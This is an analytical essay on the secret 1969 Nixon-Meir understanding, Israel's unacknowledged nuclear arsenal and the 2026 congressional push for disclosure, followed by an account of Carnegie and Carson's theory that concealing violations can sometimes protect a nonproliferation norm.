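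Burr and Cohen could not tell in 2014 whether Nixon received the memorandum, and they treated it as a possible draft. *The Rogers Plan*, a chapter of the State Department's official documentary history, records that Kissinger sent the memorandum "for action" and that Nixon approved it, cancelling a planned meeting of a special NSC committee on the subject. The memorandum was therefore a basis for policy, but it probably did not change Nixon's mind about the aircraft, because Kissinger had told Richardson on 16 July, three days before the memorandum's date, that the president was "leery" of using them as leverage. Burr and Cohen suspect that Kissinger had adjusted his views to suit Nixon's.

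### The meeting with Rabin

The policy Nixon approved still aimed, on paper, to stop the bomb. Richardson and Packard were to ask Israel to sign the NPT and to accept that "introducing" nuclear weapons meant possessing them. But Nixon did not authorize them to link arms deliveries explicitly to Israel's answers, according to Israel365 News' *Declassified Nixon-era Documents Show US Eager to Curb Israeli Nuclear Ambitions*. Rogers did not want to threaten the deliveries openly either.

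Rabin met the two men on 29 July. Richardson read him a long statement calling the program "a direct threat to United States national security". Richardson then asked where Israel stood on the NPT, whether it would promise not to possess nuclear weapons, and whether it would promise not to produce or deploy the Jericho.

Rabin said that Israel was still studying the NPT, and he would not agree to any definition of "introduce". He said the United States already had a close look at Israel's nuclear work through its visits to Dimona, where everything seemed to be working as agreed. But Israel had tightly restricted that month's visit. The only pressure the Americans applied was to refuse Rabin's request for the first Phantoms a month early, in August.

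They set no deadline for a reply. Richardson had hoped to go back to Rabin after a week, but the White House apparently did not support this. When he raised the matter again in late August, Rabin said it was a difficult subject for his government so close to an election, and that Golda Meir would deal with it when she met Nixon.

By the time Golda Meir arrived, American officials thought it might be too late to prevent an Israeli bomb. A State Department paper of 19 September, cleared with the CIA and other agencies, concluded that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". The department nevertheless advised Nixon to ask Meir for a promise that Israel would not possess one. It also warned him that if an Israeli bomb became known, most of the world would blame the United States, "however unjustly". This warning could be read as a reason to press Meir or as a reason to keep the bomb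 secret.

### What Nixon and Meir agreed

Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. No record of what they said has surfaced in either country's archives. Nixon told Ambassador Barbour that he had dictated one, and Barbour and Sisco tried for weeks to see it. One of Kissinger's staff supported them, arguing that the people carrying out the president's policy ought to know what it was. Kissinger wrote "have never seen" across the top of the request.

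Historians have therefore had to reconstruct the understanding, and their best evidence concerns what Nixon asked of Israel. Kissinger later reminded Nixon in writing that Nixon had stressed his main concern to Meir, which was that Israel "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program". Kissinger had been in another meeting at the time and was relying on what Nixon told him, but he had little reason to invent the request, since he was writing to the only American who had been in the room. The request explicitly rules out testing, and "no visible introduction" can naturally be read as also ruling out declaring or otherwise displaying the weapons.

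No document records what Nixon offered in return. Cohen and Burr, in the 2006 article that the National Security Archive posted with its documents, infer that he agreed to stop pressing Israel, because the pressure did stop. Rabin's later remark to Kissinger supports this inference. He cited the conversation as the reason Israel's refusal to sign the NPT should come as no surprise, which he would hardly have done if Nixon had demanded a signature. In his memoirs, Rabin wrote only that the two leaders' understandings were informal and unrecorded.

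It is less certain that Meir told Nixon outright that Israel had the bomb. She never gave her account. "I could not quote him then," she said of Nixon, "and I will not quote him now." Cohen and Burr think she probably did tell him, in some form. She had believed since the early 1960s that Israel should tell the Americans the truth and explain its reasons, and Nixon said on television in 1992 that he had known for certain, though he would not reveal his source. He could have learned it elsewhere. Earlier that September, Helms had sent him an envelope marked for the president alone, which is still in the NSSM 40 file but is empty.

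### From "standing down" to Congress

Rabin answered Richardson's three questions in October, first informally through Kissinger. He said Israel would not "become a nuclear power", would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972, and would leave the decision on the NPT to its next government. Kissinger asked him how a country could possess nuclear weapons without being a nuclear power. Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording.

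He gave Richardson a slightly different version on 15 October, saying that introduction meant "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country". Richardson thanked him for a reply that was "both responsive and succinct", but two days later told Nixon that it was "not directly responsive to our request". Richardson also noticed that a promise not to deploy missiles for three years in effect confirmed that Israel meant to deploy them later.

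Rabin pointed out that his wording followed the NPT's. Kissinger welcomed this, because he could now record that Israel had privately accepted the treaty's main obligation, not to make nuclear weapons. But under the treaty's 1967 cut-off, Israel could build as many bombs as it liked without ever becoming a nuclear-weapon state. Kissinger seems to have wanted the assurance mainly for the record. He told Nixon in November that it would provide "a rationale for standing down", and that Washington had pushed the issue as far as it constructively could.

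In January 1970, officials who didn't know about the understanding, including Sisco and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Earle Wheeler, still wanted to press Israel urgently to sign the NPT. On 23 February Rabin went alone to Kissinger's office and told him that, in light of Nixon's conversation with Meir, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". Rabin asked for an assurance that the United States would not connect the treaty with arms sales. Kissinger was noncommittal and said he would pass on the message.

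The White House had also decided to end the visits to Dimona, but did not tell the officials who arranged them. In June 1970 Robert Munn, who worked on Israel at the State Department, was still trying to schedule the next one. Laird later recalled that Kissinger kept the department's proposal away from the review group because he feared being outvoted. If Laird remembered correctly, most of Nixon's senior advisers had still not accepted the policy nine months after the president adopted it.

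Israel kept its side of the bargain when Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in October 1973. According to Cohen and Burr, it avoided any public display of its nuclear capability even at the worst moments of that war.

By then the Americans were less able to plead uncertainty. In an estimate dated 23 August 1974, included in Jewish Virtual Library's *Richard Nixon Administration*, the intelligence agencies concluded that Israel had produced nuclear weapons. A year later a congressman asked the State Department what it knew, and officials debated whether to endorse the CIA's conclusion. They preferred a vaguer answer because, according to a memorandum of 15 October 1975, a plain statement "would have the effect of fact" if it leaked, with serious political repercussions in the Middle East and among American allies. Alfred Atherton, who co-wrote the memorandum, had been present in 1969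 when Rabin gave Richardson his formal answers. The department refused to endorse the CIA's conclusion even in a classified hearing.

Kissinger had argued for secrecy mainly to avoid provoking the Arabs and the Soviets. Six years later, secrecy also meant keeping an official American judgement from Congress. No text of the bargain exists, so the terms below are inferred from what the two governments did up to 1975.

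| | What it gained | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No Israeli test or announcement for Arab governments or the Soviet Union to answer | The visits to Dimona, its only direct view of the site |
| | No public fight over the Phantoms | The use of arms sales to limit the program |
| | An assurance from Rabin that it could put on file | Israel's signature on the NPT, and candour with Congress |
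| **Israel** | Its nuclear weapons, and the Phantoms | A full nuclear test to prove that its designs worked |
| | An end to American pressure over the NPT | The open deterrent that Rabin had said such weapons required |
| | American help in keeping the matter unofficial | The freedom to discuss its own arsenal openly |

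## How has the official silence survived so much exposure?

Since the 1974 American intelligence estimate, a technician has given a newspaper photographs of Israeli weapon components, an Israeli prime minister has listed his country among nuclear powers, and a cabinet minister has talked on the radio about dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza. Kristensen and Norris (2014) write in *Israel’s Nuclear Weapons, 2014* that Israel's possession of the bomb is "generally accepted by friend and foe alike".

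A leak changes what people believe, but it does not oblige any government to act. An Arab leader can treat a newspaper report as unconfirmed, and an American president can decline to make the legal findings that would trigger sanctions. Both would find that harder after an official statement from Israel or the United States. The Arab leader's opponents at home would ask what he planned to do about the Israeli bomb, and if he did nothing, people would see that as his choice. Most governments would rather avoid the question, so they have had little reason to confirm a leak officially.

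### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to watch for nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. A month later the National Security Council had a memorandum on the flash, titled "South Atlantic Nuclear Event", which the Nuclear Threat Initiative cites in its profile of Israel.

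Experts still dispute whether there was an explosion and, if there was, who caused it. American intelligence officials believed at the time that Israel had tested a bomb with South African logistical support, according to *The Only Mystery About Israel’s Nukes Is When They Might Be Used*, an article on the advocacy site Progressive Hub that cites the Federation of American Scientists. But President Carter's panel of outside scientists concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not nuclear. Readings from the satellite's two light sensors had differed more than they should have, nobody had confirmed any fallout, and the panel thought a tiny meteoroid hitting the satellite could have produced a similar signal.

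Others pointed to underwater sounds that US Navy scientists traced to the same part of the ocean. Researchers later argued that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep was also consistent with a nuclear test. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had conducted one. The case for a test has grown stronger, but nobody has produced the bomb debris that would settle the matter.

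The panel's stated reasons concerned the satellite data, so Progressive Hub goes too far in blaming its conclusion on a premise that the administration knew was false, that Israel had no nuclear weapons. But Carter had good reasons to welcome the conclusion. Under the Glenn amendment, which Congress had passed two years before, a finding that Israel had set off a bomb would have put American aid at risk. A test would also have broken the 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which Israel has ratified, and arguably the non-introduction pledge even as Rabin had defined it. Israel denies having carried out a test, according to a CNN report in Ta Nea's *Το Ισραήλ διαθέτει επίσης πρόγραμμα πυρηνικών όπλων* (2025), and these commitments may explain why it departs from its usual silence here.

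### Vanunu's photographs

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked as a technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* of London a detailed technical account of the weapons program and photographs of weapon components. Experts the newspaper consulted inferred that Israel had between 100 and 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Before the story appeared, Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome, abducted him and took him to Israel, where a court tried him in secret. He served 18 years in prison for treason and still may not leave the country or meet foreigners, according to NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran’s nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own*.

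Israel punished Mordechai Vanunu so heavily that it all but confirmed he had given away real secrets. But because the trial was closed, no official had to tell the public which of his claims were true. Other governments could believe everything he said and still point out, correctly, that Israel had not confirmed it.

American documents have also leaked or been released, with as little effect. A 2004 book reproduced a secret Defense Intelligence Agency report that put the arsenal at 60 to 80 warheads in 1999. The Federation of American Scientists has excerpts of the report on its website. In 2015 the Pentagon released a 1987 study of Israeli military technology after the researcher Grant Smith sued for it. The Nation described the release as a reluctant confirmation that Israel has the bomb, and Smith thought it was the first official recognition. Both descriptions seem too generous, because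 outside analysts wrote the study, the Pentagon released it because of a lawsuit, and no official endorsed its contents.

### Slips of the tongue

Officials have also given the secret away by accident. On 5 December 2006 Robert Gates, President George W. Bush's nominee for defence secretary, told a Senate committee that Iran might want nuclear weapons because it was surrounded by countries that had them, including "the Israelis to the west and us in the Persian Gulf". Six days later Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, told a German television channel that Iran was "aspiring to have nuclear weapons, as America, France, Israel, Russia". His aides later said he had not meant to confirm anything.

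In a letter, thirty Democratic members of Congress called Gates's testimony a "direct acknowledgment" by a senior incoming official (Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, 2026). Gates was under oath and had once run the CIA, so his words are good evidence of what he believed. But he had not yet taken office, and the administration did not adopt his statement. The Senate confirmed him the next day, 95 to 2.

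Benjamin Netanyahu was more careful in 2018, when a CNN interviewer asked him for a yes or no. He replied, "We've always been the first to say we wouldn't introduce it," a slightly garbled version of the pledge that Common Dreams' *Who Is the Real Nuclear Threat?* (2018) quotes.

The most alarming slip came on 5 November 2023, a month into the war in Gaza. A radio interviewer asked Israel's heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, about dropping a nuclear bomb on the territory. "That's one way," he said. *Gaza, Hiroshima and the Nuclear Arsenal Israel Will Not Acknowledge* (2026) recounts that Netanyahu repudiated the remark and suspended Eliyahu from cabinet meetings, and that Eliyahu then claimed to have spoken metaphorically. Netanyahu's office called the remark detached from reality, which left open whether Israel had a bomb to drop. Eliyahu sat in neither the war cabinet nor the security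 cabinet and had no say over nuclear weapons. Russia's foreign ministry asked whether his words amounted to an official admission, but no government treated them as one.

These retractions fooled hardly anyone. They only had to give other governments an official statement that they could accept if they wanted to.

### Who may speak

Israeli law helps to maintain the silence. The military censor, an army officer acting under British-era emergency regulations, can require journalists to submit articles on security matters before publication. Although censorship cannot keep foreigners from knowing about the arsenal, it stops Israeli newspapers from reporting it as fact on their own authority. Readers abroad might take such reports as a sign of official approval. Officials and technicians who reveal secrets risk prosecution, as Vanunu's case showed.

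American officials work under rules that are mostly secret. The Energy Department has released its 2012 classification bulletin on foreign nuclear capabilities, WNP-136, only with heavy redactions. The rules also seem to be enforced unequally, since the Center for Public Integrity (2014), an investigative news organisation, reports that former cabinet members such as Gates get away with candour but junior officials do not.

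James Doyle, an analyst at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, published an article in 2013 arguing against nuclear weapons. It noted that they had not deterred Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973. Officials declared the article classified after it had appeared, and in 2014 Doyle lost his job in what the laboratory called a layoff. People who have left office have less to fear. *World nuclear forces*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites former president Jimmy Carter and former secretary of state Colin Powell as having acknowledged Israel's weapons. Powell did so in a private email that hackers made public.

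Congress has also been careful. In 2008 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published a 61-page report on the danger of a Middle Eastern nuclear arms race, with chapters on Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey. The report addressed Israel's arsenal in a footnote, which said that the report "does not take a position" on whether the weapons exist and that the neighbours' perception mattered more than the reality.

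Every president since Bill Clinton has also signed a letter indicating that American arms control efforts would not target Israel, according to a campaign group's report excerpted in Beyond Nuclear International's *A new report from ICAN looks at the reality and implications* (2024). None of the letters is public, so outsiders cannot tell how firmly they commit a president or whether they mention nuclear weapons. Israel would have reason to ask for such letters, because the Nixon-Meir understanding left no text that could bind later presidents.

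### The Symington and Glenn amendments

People usually cite two American laws from the 1970s to explain what the United States would lose by admitting that Israel has nuclear weapons. The laws, amendments by Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn, are now part of the Arms Export Control Act, and neither penalises a country simply for having the bomb or for admitting it. Husseini's *Rubio Refuses to Address Threat of Israel's Nuclear Weapons* quotes a 2020 article in which Archbishop Desmond Tutu described them more broadly, as banning aid to "countries that acquire nuclear weapons".

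| Provision | What the president must find | Penalty | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | Since August 1977 the country has supplied or received uranium-enrichment technology without full international inspection | Loss of most economic and military aid | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests, and that he has reliable assurances that the country will not acquire or develop nuclear weapons |
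| Glenn (1977), on reprocessing | Since August 1977 the country has supplied or received reprocessing technology | The same | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or endanger common defence and security |
| Glenn, on bombs (1994 version) | A country outside the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states has received or set off a nuclear device | Loss of aid, arms sales, military credit and more | The president can delay the penalty for a short time, but needs an act of Congress to waive it |
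| Glenn, on designs (1994 version) | Such a country has sought and received bomb designs or components | The same | The president certifies serious harm to vital US interests |

An announcement by Israel or the United States would therefore not trigger either law by itself. France supplied the reactor and the reprocessing plant long before August 1977. The only suspected Israeli test was in 1979, and the current clause on detonations covers only those after the 1994 law took effect. Congress could have made possession the trigger, as it did for Pakistan in 1985 with the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Aid stopped in 1990 when President George H. W. Bush could not certify this.

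Acknowledgement would matter less directly, through the Symington waiver. No president could claim reliable assurances that Israel would not acquire nuclear weapons after admitting that Israel already had them. If someone then produced evidence that Israel had imported enrichment technology since 1977, the president could no longer use the waiver to excuse it. Critics would certainly start looking for such evidence. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) reports that in 1965 American officials realised a uranium plant in Pennsylvania was missing hundreds of pounds of weapons-grade material, which some intelligence officials believed had gone to Israel. That loss is too old to trigger the amendments, but an official admission would make questions about it harder to avoid.

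Congress can also change the rules. After India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, President Clinton imposed the Glenn penalties, and within months Congress let him waive many of them. The lawmakers who signed the 2026 letter cited earlier exemptions for both countries and offered to legislate again if disclosure about Israel caused legal trouble. So the two amendments are a weaker reason for silence than people often suppose. But a president who asked Congress for an exemption would have to defend the Israeli arsenal in open debate, which presidents have avoided since 1969.

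### The challenge of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, partly to keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran fired back, and in March its missiles struck Dimona and Arad, two cities near the reactor. The strikes caused no radioactive incident but exposed gaps in Israel's air defences, according to *Some House Democrats press Trump to break silence on Israel’s nuclear arsenal*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In their letter, the House Democrats described the nuclear facilities themselves as the target.

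At a public hearing on 25 March, Representative Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, asked Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, what nuclear capability Israel had. DiNanno replied, "I can't comment on that specific question."

Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 4 May. They asked how many nuclear weapons Israel has, what types they are, and whether Dimona makes plutonium. They also asked whether Israel had told the United States what would lead it to use a nuclear weapon, whether it had promised not to use one against Iran, and what the administration would do if Israel did use one. Three of their eleven questions concerned the official silence, including who had ordered it and whom it covered.

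Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, called the letter a rare congressional challenge to the policy. "This is something that people did not dare do before," Avner Cohen told the Post. Challenging the policy had become less risky for Democrats. In April, a record 40 Democratic senators had voted to block arms transfers to Israel, and 80 percent of Democrats now viewed the country unfavourably.

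The Post reported that some Trump administration officials had similar worries about the weapons. One described "a low boil of unease" about what might make Israel use them. Officials had often discussed what would happen if missiles overwhelmed Israel's air defences and killed unusually large numbers of civilians, and some feared that Israel's threshold for nuclear use was lower than they had thought. These officials spoke anonymously, and nobody has published evidence that Israel considered a nuclear strike in the war. But their accounts suggest that the Americans had been fighting beside Israel while unsure of its intentions.

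Castro asked Rubio in person before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 3 June whether Israel has nuclear weapons. Rubio said that "most of the world assesses that they do", though the Israelis had never admitted it in public (Aydogan, 2026, *Rubio dodges Israel nuclear question, pushes for ‘classified’ setting*). He called Israel's non-acknowledgement "a feature of our foreign policy" and offered a fuller answer in a classified setting.

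CNN thought this was perhaps the frankest public assessment ever by an American diplomat. Rubio spoke openly about the policy, but on the weapons he described only what the world believes and left out what the US government knows, much as the 2008 Senate report did. His offer of a classified answer goes further than the State Department did in 1975, when it would not endorse the CIA's conclusion even in private.

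The silence has held since then. On 14 July Netanyahu joked in a speech about a "textile factory" meeting with the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, alluding to the story an Israeli official told Ambassador Reid's party in 1960. In November a State Department spokesman told CNN that the department does not comment on "specific platforms and postures".

### Ninety warheads

That month Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that Israel has about 90 warheads, according to Israel National News' *Study* (2026). The figure has not changed for years, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2022) also put it at roughly 90. The *Notebook* explained that, without official figures, the researchers work mainly from Israel's stock of weapons-grade plutonium and the missiles, aircraft and submarines that could carry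 a bomb.

An estimate cited in the study puts Israel's plutonium stock at 800 to 1,000 kilograms at the start of 2025, enough for 160 to 250 warheads at four or five kilograms each. The researchers assume that Israel keeps much of the plutonium in reserve because it has a limited number of ways to deliver a bomb. *New report puts Israel's arsenal at 90 warheads* (Isaacson, 2026) lists up to 50 Jericho missiles, one or two squadrons of F-16s and six submarines. Ninety warheads would be less than one percent of the world total, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put at about 12,187.

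Satellite pictures also show the largest construction project at Dimona in decades, including a round structure about as wide as the existing reactor. The researchers found no evidence that it is a second reactor and think the work may be meant to keep the old one running. An inspector could settle the question quickly, but Israel does not allow inspectors at the site. After sixty years, outsiders are confident that the arsenal exists, but its size remains uncertain by a factor of two or more.

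### The case for speaking, and Kroenig's warning

Castro told CNN that American ambiguity "has become reckless and dangerous". He argues that the war exposes American troops to decisions that Congress cannot assess without knowing Israel's red lines. He and his colleagues also argue that the United States, which speaks openly about every other nuclear power, cannot have a coherent policy on the nuclear programs of Iran and Saudi Arabia while refusing to discuss Israel's.

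Cohen had argued for change much earlier, for Israel's own benefit. In The Washington Times (2009), he called the Nixon-Meir understandings "anachronistic" and wrote that secrecy made Israel's bomb look sinful, though he considered Israel a mature and responsible nuclear state. He wanted an open agreement, modelled on the American nuclear deal with India, that would also let Israel take part in arms control talks. In exchange, he thought Israel should consider limiting its own program if that could credibly prevent an Iranian bomb.

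Some Israeli strategists want more openness for a different reason. In June the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, published an argument for gradual "selective nuclear disclosure" to strengthen deterrence against Iran and its allies. If Israel followed this advice, it would be publicizing its weapons without offering to limit them.

Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, warned in the same CNN report that an Israeli announcement "may increase pressures on other countries in the region to follow suit". Those countries have believed in the Israeli bomb for half a century, but an announcement could still add pressure if they have held back partly because they are free to ignore it. Nobody can test this without taking the risk. Kroenig was also warning about a declaration by Israel, whereas Castro is asking the American government to answer a question. An American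 answer might cause less of a shock, though a rival government looking for a pretext would probably not care which country had spoken.

The Israeli government has its own reasons to maintain the silence. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association in Washington, told the Post that non-recognition lets Israel direct attention to other countries' nuclear activities.

Rubio could address Castro's worry about the war by telling Congress about Israel's red lines in a classified briefing, without acknowledging anything in public. That would not answer the complaint about a double standard, because foreign governments would not hear the briefing. Castro told the Post that he might accept classified answers to some of his questions, but not about whether Israel has nuclear weapons.

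## Can hiding a violation protect a norm?

Kroenig's warning that an Israeli announcement could push other countries towards the bomb goes against the common belief that exposing rule-breakers strengthens a rule. The American lawyer Louis Brandeis gave this belief its best-known form in 1914, when he wrote that sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants.

Many scholars of international relations agree with him. Those who study norms find that public criticism can lead to sanctions and domestic pressure that make a government give way. Those who study treaties add that governments often fear being the only ones to keep a promise. If they trust someone to catch and name violators, they can comply without that fear, which is one reason so many treaties come with inspectors.

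In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson accept that this is often right. But they argue that exposure can also damage a rule, and that a government trying to uphold the rule will sometimes do better to hide a violation.

### How exposure can backfire

Carnegie and Carson describe two ways that hiding a violation can protect a norm. One, which they call pessimism, they take from mid-century sociologists such as Erving Goffman. People obey many rules partly because they overestimate how many others do, and therefore how much disapproval they would face for breaking them. Someone who learns that cheating is common will expect less disapproval. Carnegie and Carson think governments reason similarly, especially when a norm is new and few have committed to it. One more exposure changes little if governments already assume that everyone cheats.

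The other mechanism is threat. A government that learns its rival is building a bomb may want one too, no matter how much it values the norm. This applies to arms control, ceasefires and trade, where one party's violation directly harms another. It hardly applies to human rights treaties, because a government's abuse of its own citizens seldom endangers its neighbours.

Either mechanism can produce a reactive violation, meaning a breach that someone commits because another party's breach became known.

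### A game with three players

Carnegie and Carson turn the argument into a game between three states. A may break the rule, E enforces it, and B is a bystander that has obeyed it so far. The game runs in this order:

1. Chance determines whether A would gain a lot or a little from the weapon. B knows only the odds.
2. A decides whether to break the rule. E sees what A does, and B does not.
3. If A has broken the rule, chance determines whether E can punish it severely or only lightly.
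4. E either reveals the violation or hides it, at a small cost to itself.
5. If E reveals it, A either gives up its program and goes unpunished, or carries on and takes the punishment.
6. B decides whether to break the rule too.

E wants as many states as possible to comply. It cannot accuse A falsely, because B believes only evidence.

B's choice depends on three quantities, given here in simpler notation than the original. Let *b* be what B would gain from having the weapon, *d* the extra security it would get from matching A if A had one, and *v* what B would lose by weakening the rule. If *b* is larger than *v*, B will build the weapon whatever A does. If *b* + *d* is smaller than *v*, B will not build it even if it knows that A has. E gains nothing by hiding the violation from either kind of bystander. Hiding it can help only when *b* < *v* < *b* + *d*, because B will then build the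 weapon if and only if A does.

When E says nothing, this bystander, B, has to guess whether A is secretly cheating. If B puts the chance at *h*, it will hold back as long as *h* × *d* is less than *v* − *b*. For example, if matching A is worth 4 units to B (*d* = 4) and breaking the rule would otherwise leave B 1 unit worse off (*v* − *b* = 1), B will hold back as long as it puts the chance that A is cheating below one in four.

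E will therefore reveal a violation if it expects A to back down, because B will then see that the rule works and that A is no longer a danger. E will also reveal it if B would hold back anyway. E will hide the violation only if A won't back down and finding out would lead B to follow A.

This result depends on B's ignorance. In an online appendix, Carnegie and Carson also solve the game with everyone's motives known, and E never hides anything. B can work out what A has done, so E would only lose by hiding it. The real world has many bystanders, and E may have a reason to hide the violation as long as at least one of them is still in doubt.

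The formal model also covers only part of the argument. To solve the game, Carnegie and Carson assume that a state's gain from complying does not depend on how many others comply. As they say in the appendix, this rules out any effect of the general rate of compliance, which is what pessimism is about. The formal result therefore supports only the threat mechanism, and the case for the pessimism mechanism rests on the sociology and on what American officials wrote.

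### Thirteen nuclear programs

To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson looked at how the United States treated secret nuclear weapons programs that were active after 1967, when the norm was taking its modern form. They left out countries that had openly shown they had the bomb, which left 13 cases, with Iraq counted twice. They used declassified documents, and histories where necessary, to establish what American officials had expected at the time.

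| | Officials thought they could reverse the program | Officials thought they could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others would follow** | Algeria, Libya: publicised | Argentina, Brazil: publicised |
| **High risk that others would follow** | North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990: publicised | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990: hidden |

In all 13 cases, the United States did what Carnegie and Carson predicted. South Korea's program is an example of one that the United States thought it could stop. American officials discovered in 1975 that the country was working towards a bomb, and they feared that North Korea and Japan would respond. But South Korea relied on the United States for its defence and much of its trade. The Americans threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid, warned possible suppliers, and briefed newspapers anonymously.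 South Korea suspended talks on a reprocessing plant in January 1976 and the whole program that December.

India was a harder problem because nobody could hide the nuclear device it set off in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. American analysts expected India to go on and build weapons in secret, but officials hid that assessment. According to Carnegie and Carson's appendix, the State Department told its embassy in New Delhi to keep its answers to reporters "low-key", and diplomats later reminded the Indians that the United States had not criticised them in public. An intelligence review in 1985 judged that the nonproliferation regime could survive such events because its "members can pretend nothing has happened", which spared them a divisive attempt to repair the rules.

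Other officials reasoned the same way. A CIA study in 1975 argued that if new nuclear states kept their status ambiguous, other countries close to having a bomb would be reacting only to a suspicion. The 1985 review added that the norm might become "psychologically harder to breach the longer it persists overtly unbroken". A State Department paper of February 1969 predicted that news of Israel's weapons would gradually get out until people took them for granted, and Kissinger argued that summer that the trouble would start only once the weapons became public knowledge.

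These officials were writing classified papers for one another, so they probably meant what they wrote. The papers are therefore good evidence that American officials believed in hiding some violations. They are weak evidence that hiding them worked, because that depends on what Egypt or Japan would have done if the United States had spoken out.

The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because it depends on how Carnegie and Carson classified the cases. They count a program as publicised if American officials shared their intelligence with other governments, even in confidence. The United States never openly denounced South Korea's program, so someone could just as well cite it as a success for quiet pressure. Carnegie and Carson also treat a medium risk of reactive violations as a low one. Brazil and Argentina both had a medium risk, and counting it as high would have contradicted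 the theory, because the United States publicised both programs without expecting to stop them. Carnegie and Carson counted the risk as low because the two countries were talking to each other about their nuclear work, and neither thought the other meant to build a bomb.

Carnegie and Carson argue against a simpler explanation of the pattern, that the United States covers for its friends, by noting that neither India nor Iraq was an ally. The treatment of South Korea, which was an ally, also counts against that explanation. But American officials often had other reasons for silence. In the late 1980s, the United States wanted more trade with Iraq. The Reagan administration also kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device long after learning that it did, because admitting the truth would have cut off aid to a partner in the Afghan war. Carnegie and Carson concede that more than one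 motive could have been enough to produce the American response to Pakistan.

### What happens when hiding becomes a habit

Iraq should worry anyone who finds the theory attractive. It had joined the NPT and was subject to IAEA inspection. By late 1989 a high-level American assessment had concluded that Iraq was aggressively pursuing nuclear weapons, but American officials did not mention this in public or raise it with Iraq. Iraq invaded Kuwait the next year. Inspectors uncovered the full extent of the program only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, and it then became apparent that the United States had kept quiet about it.

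Hiding a violation may keep other states from arming, which helps the norm, but it leaves them unprepared for a real danger. Iraq's neighbours, for example, would presumably have wanted to know about its nuclear violations in 1989. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that states which care most about their own defence may want as much information as possible.

They also warn that concealment can damage the norm. If bystanders know that E sometimes hides violations, they cannot tell whether its silence means nobody is cheating. E could promise to reveal every violation, but it would have a strong reason to break that promise as soon as it found one it could not reverse.

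The same problem appears in the game, which has two possible outcomes under some conditions. In one, B takes E's silence as good news and complies. In the other, B takes it as bad news and builds the weapon, even if A has done nothing. An innocent A can then prove its innocence only by breaking the rule and letting E catch it, so that B sees A stop, though in practice A could invite inspectors. If E had to report every violation, only the first outcome would remain.

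Carnegie and Carson sketch what would happen if the states played the game repeatedly. B would gradually learn about A from other sources and lose confidence in E's silence. Eventually E could no longer fool B, and the norm it defended would be weaker than before. Carnegie and Carson conclude that a selective enforcer prevents more violations in the short run, when the danger of reactive violations is high, but that a monitor with no discretion may do better in the long run. They reached this conclusion by informal reasoning, without formally solving the repeated game.

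An international agency could be such a monitor, but for a long time the IAEA had few means of monitoring, and its inspectors mostly looked at facilities that governments chose to declare. A former head of the agency called it "a beat cop with a blindfold" in dealing with governments that hid their work. Carnegie and Carson think governments may have strengthened the agency after 1991 partly because they feared what American concealment was doing to the nonproliferation regime.

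As a middle course, a government can give its intelligence to an international body in confidence. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) explores this option. According to *Briefly Noted* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2021), the IAEA began accepting intelligence from member states after the discovery in Iraq, and later used American information to insist on visiting more sites in Iran. But the United States supplies more of this intelligence than anyone else, so the agency looks harder at countries like Iran than at American allies like Pakistan. The agency also learns nothing this way about a violation that the United States has decided to hide.

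### A worked example

An example with invented numbers, not taken from Carnegie and Carson's model, can show how the considerations trade off. Suppose A has broken the rule and five bystanders have not. Each bystander has a 5 percent chance of breaking it if E stays silent, 25 percent if E exposes A and A carries on, and 2 percent if E exposes A and A backs down.

| What happens | Is A still a violator? | Expected violators among the five | Expected total |
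|---|---|---|---|
| E stays silent | Yes | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| E exposes A and fails to stop it | Yes | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| E exposes A and stops it | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |

E has to choose before it knows whether exposure will work. Exposure is better than silence if the chance of reversing A's program is above about 47 percent. At 10 percent, exposure gives 2.04 expected violators, which is worse than silence, and at 60 percent it gives 0.96, which is better.

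E can also pressure A in private while staying silent in public, as the United States often did. If private pressure has a 30 percent chance of success, this gives only 0.95 expected violators, and exposure would need about a 60 percent chance of success to match it. The choice therefore depends on how much publicity adds to the pressure E could apply anyway.

The possibility of a leak weakens the case for silence. Suppose a leak would raise each bystander's chance of breaking the rule to 25 percent, the same as after a failed exposure. If exposure has only a 10 percent chance of working, silence (without private pressure) remains the better choice until the chance of a leak passes about 79 percent. If exposure has a 30 percent chance of working, that threshold drops to a little over a third.

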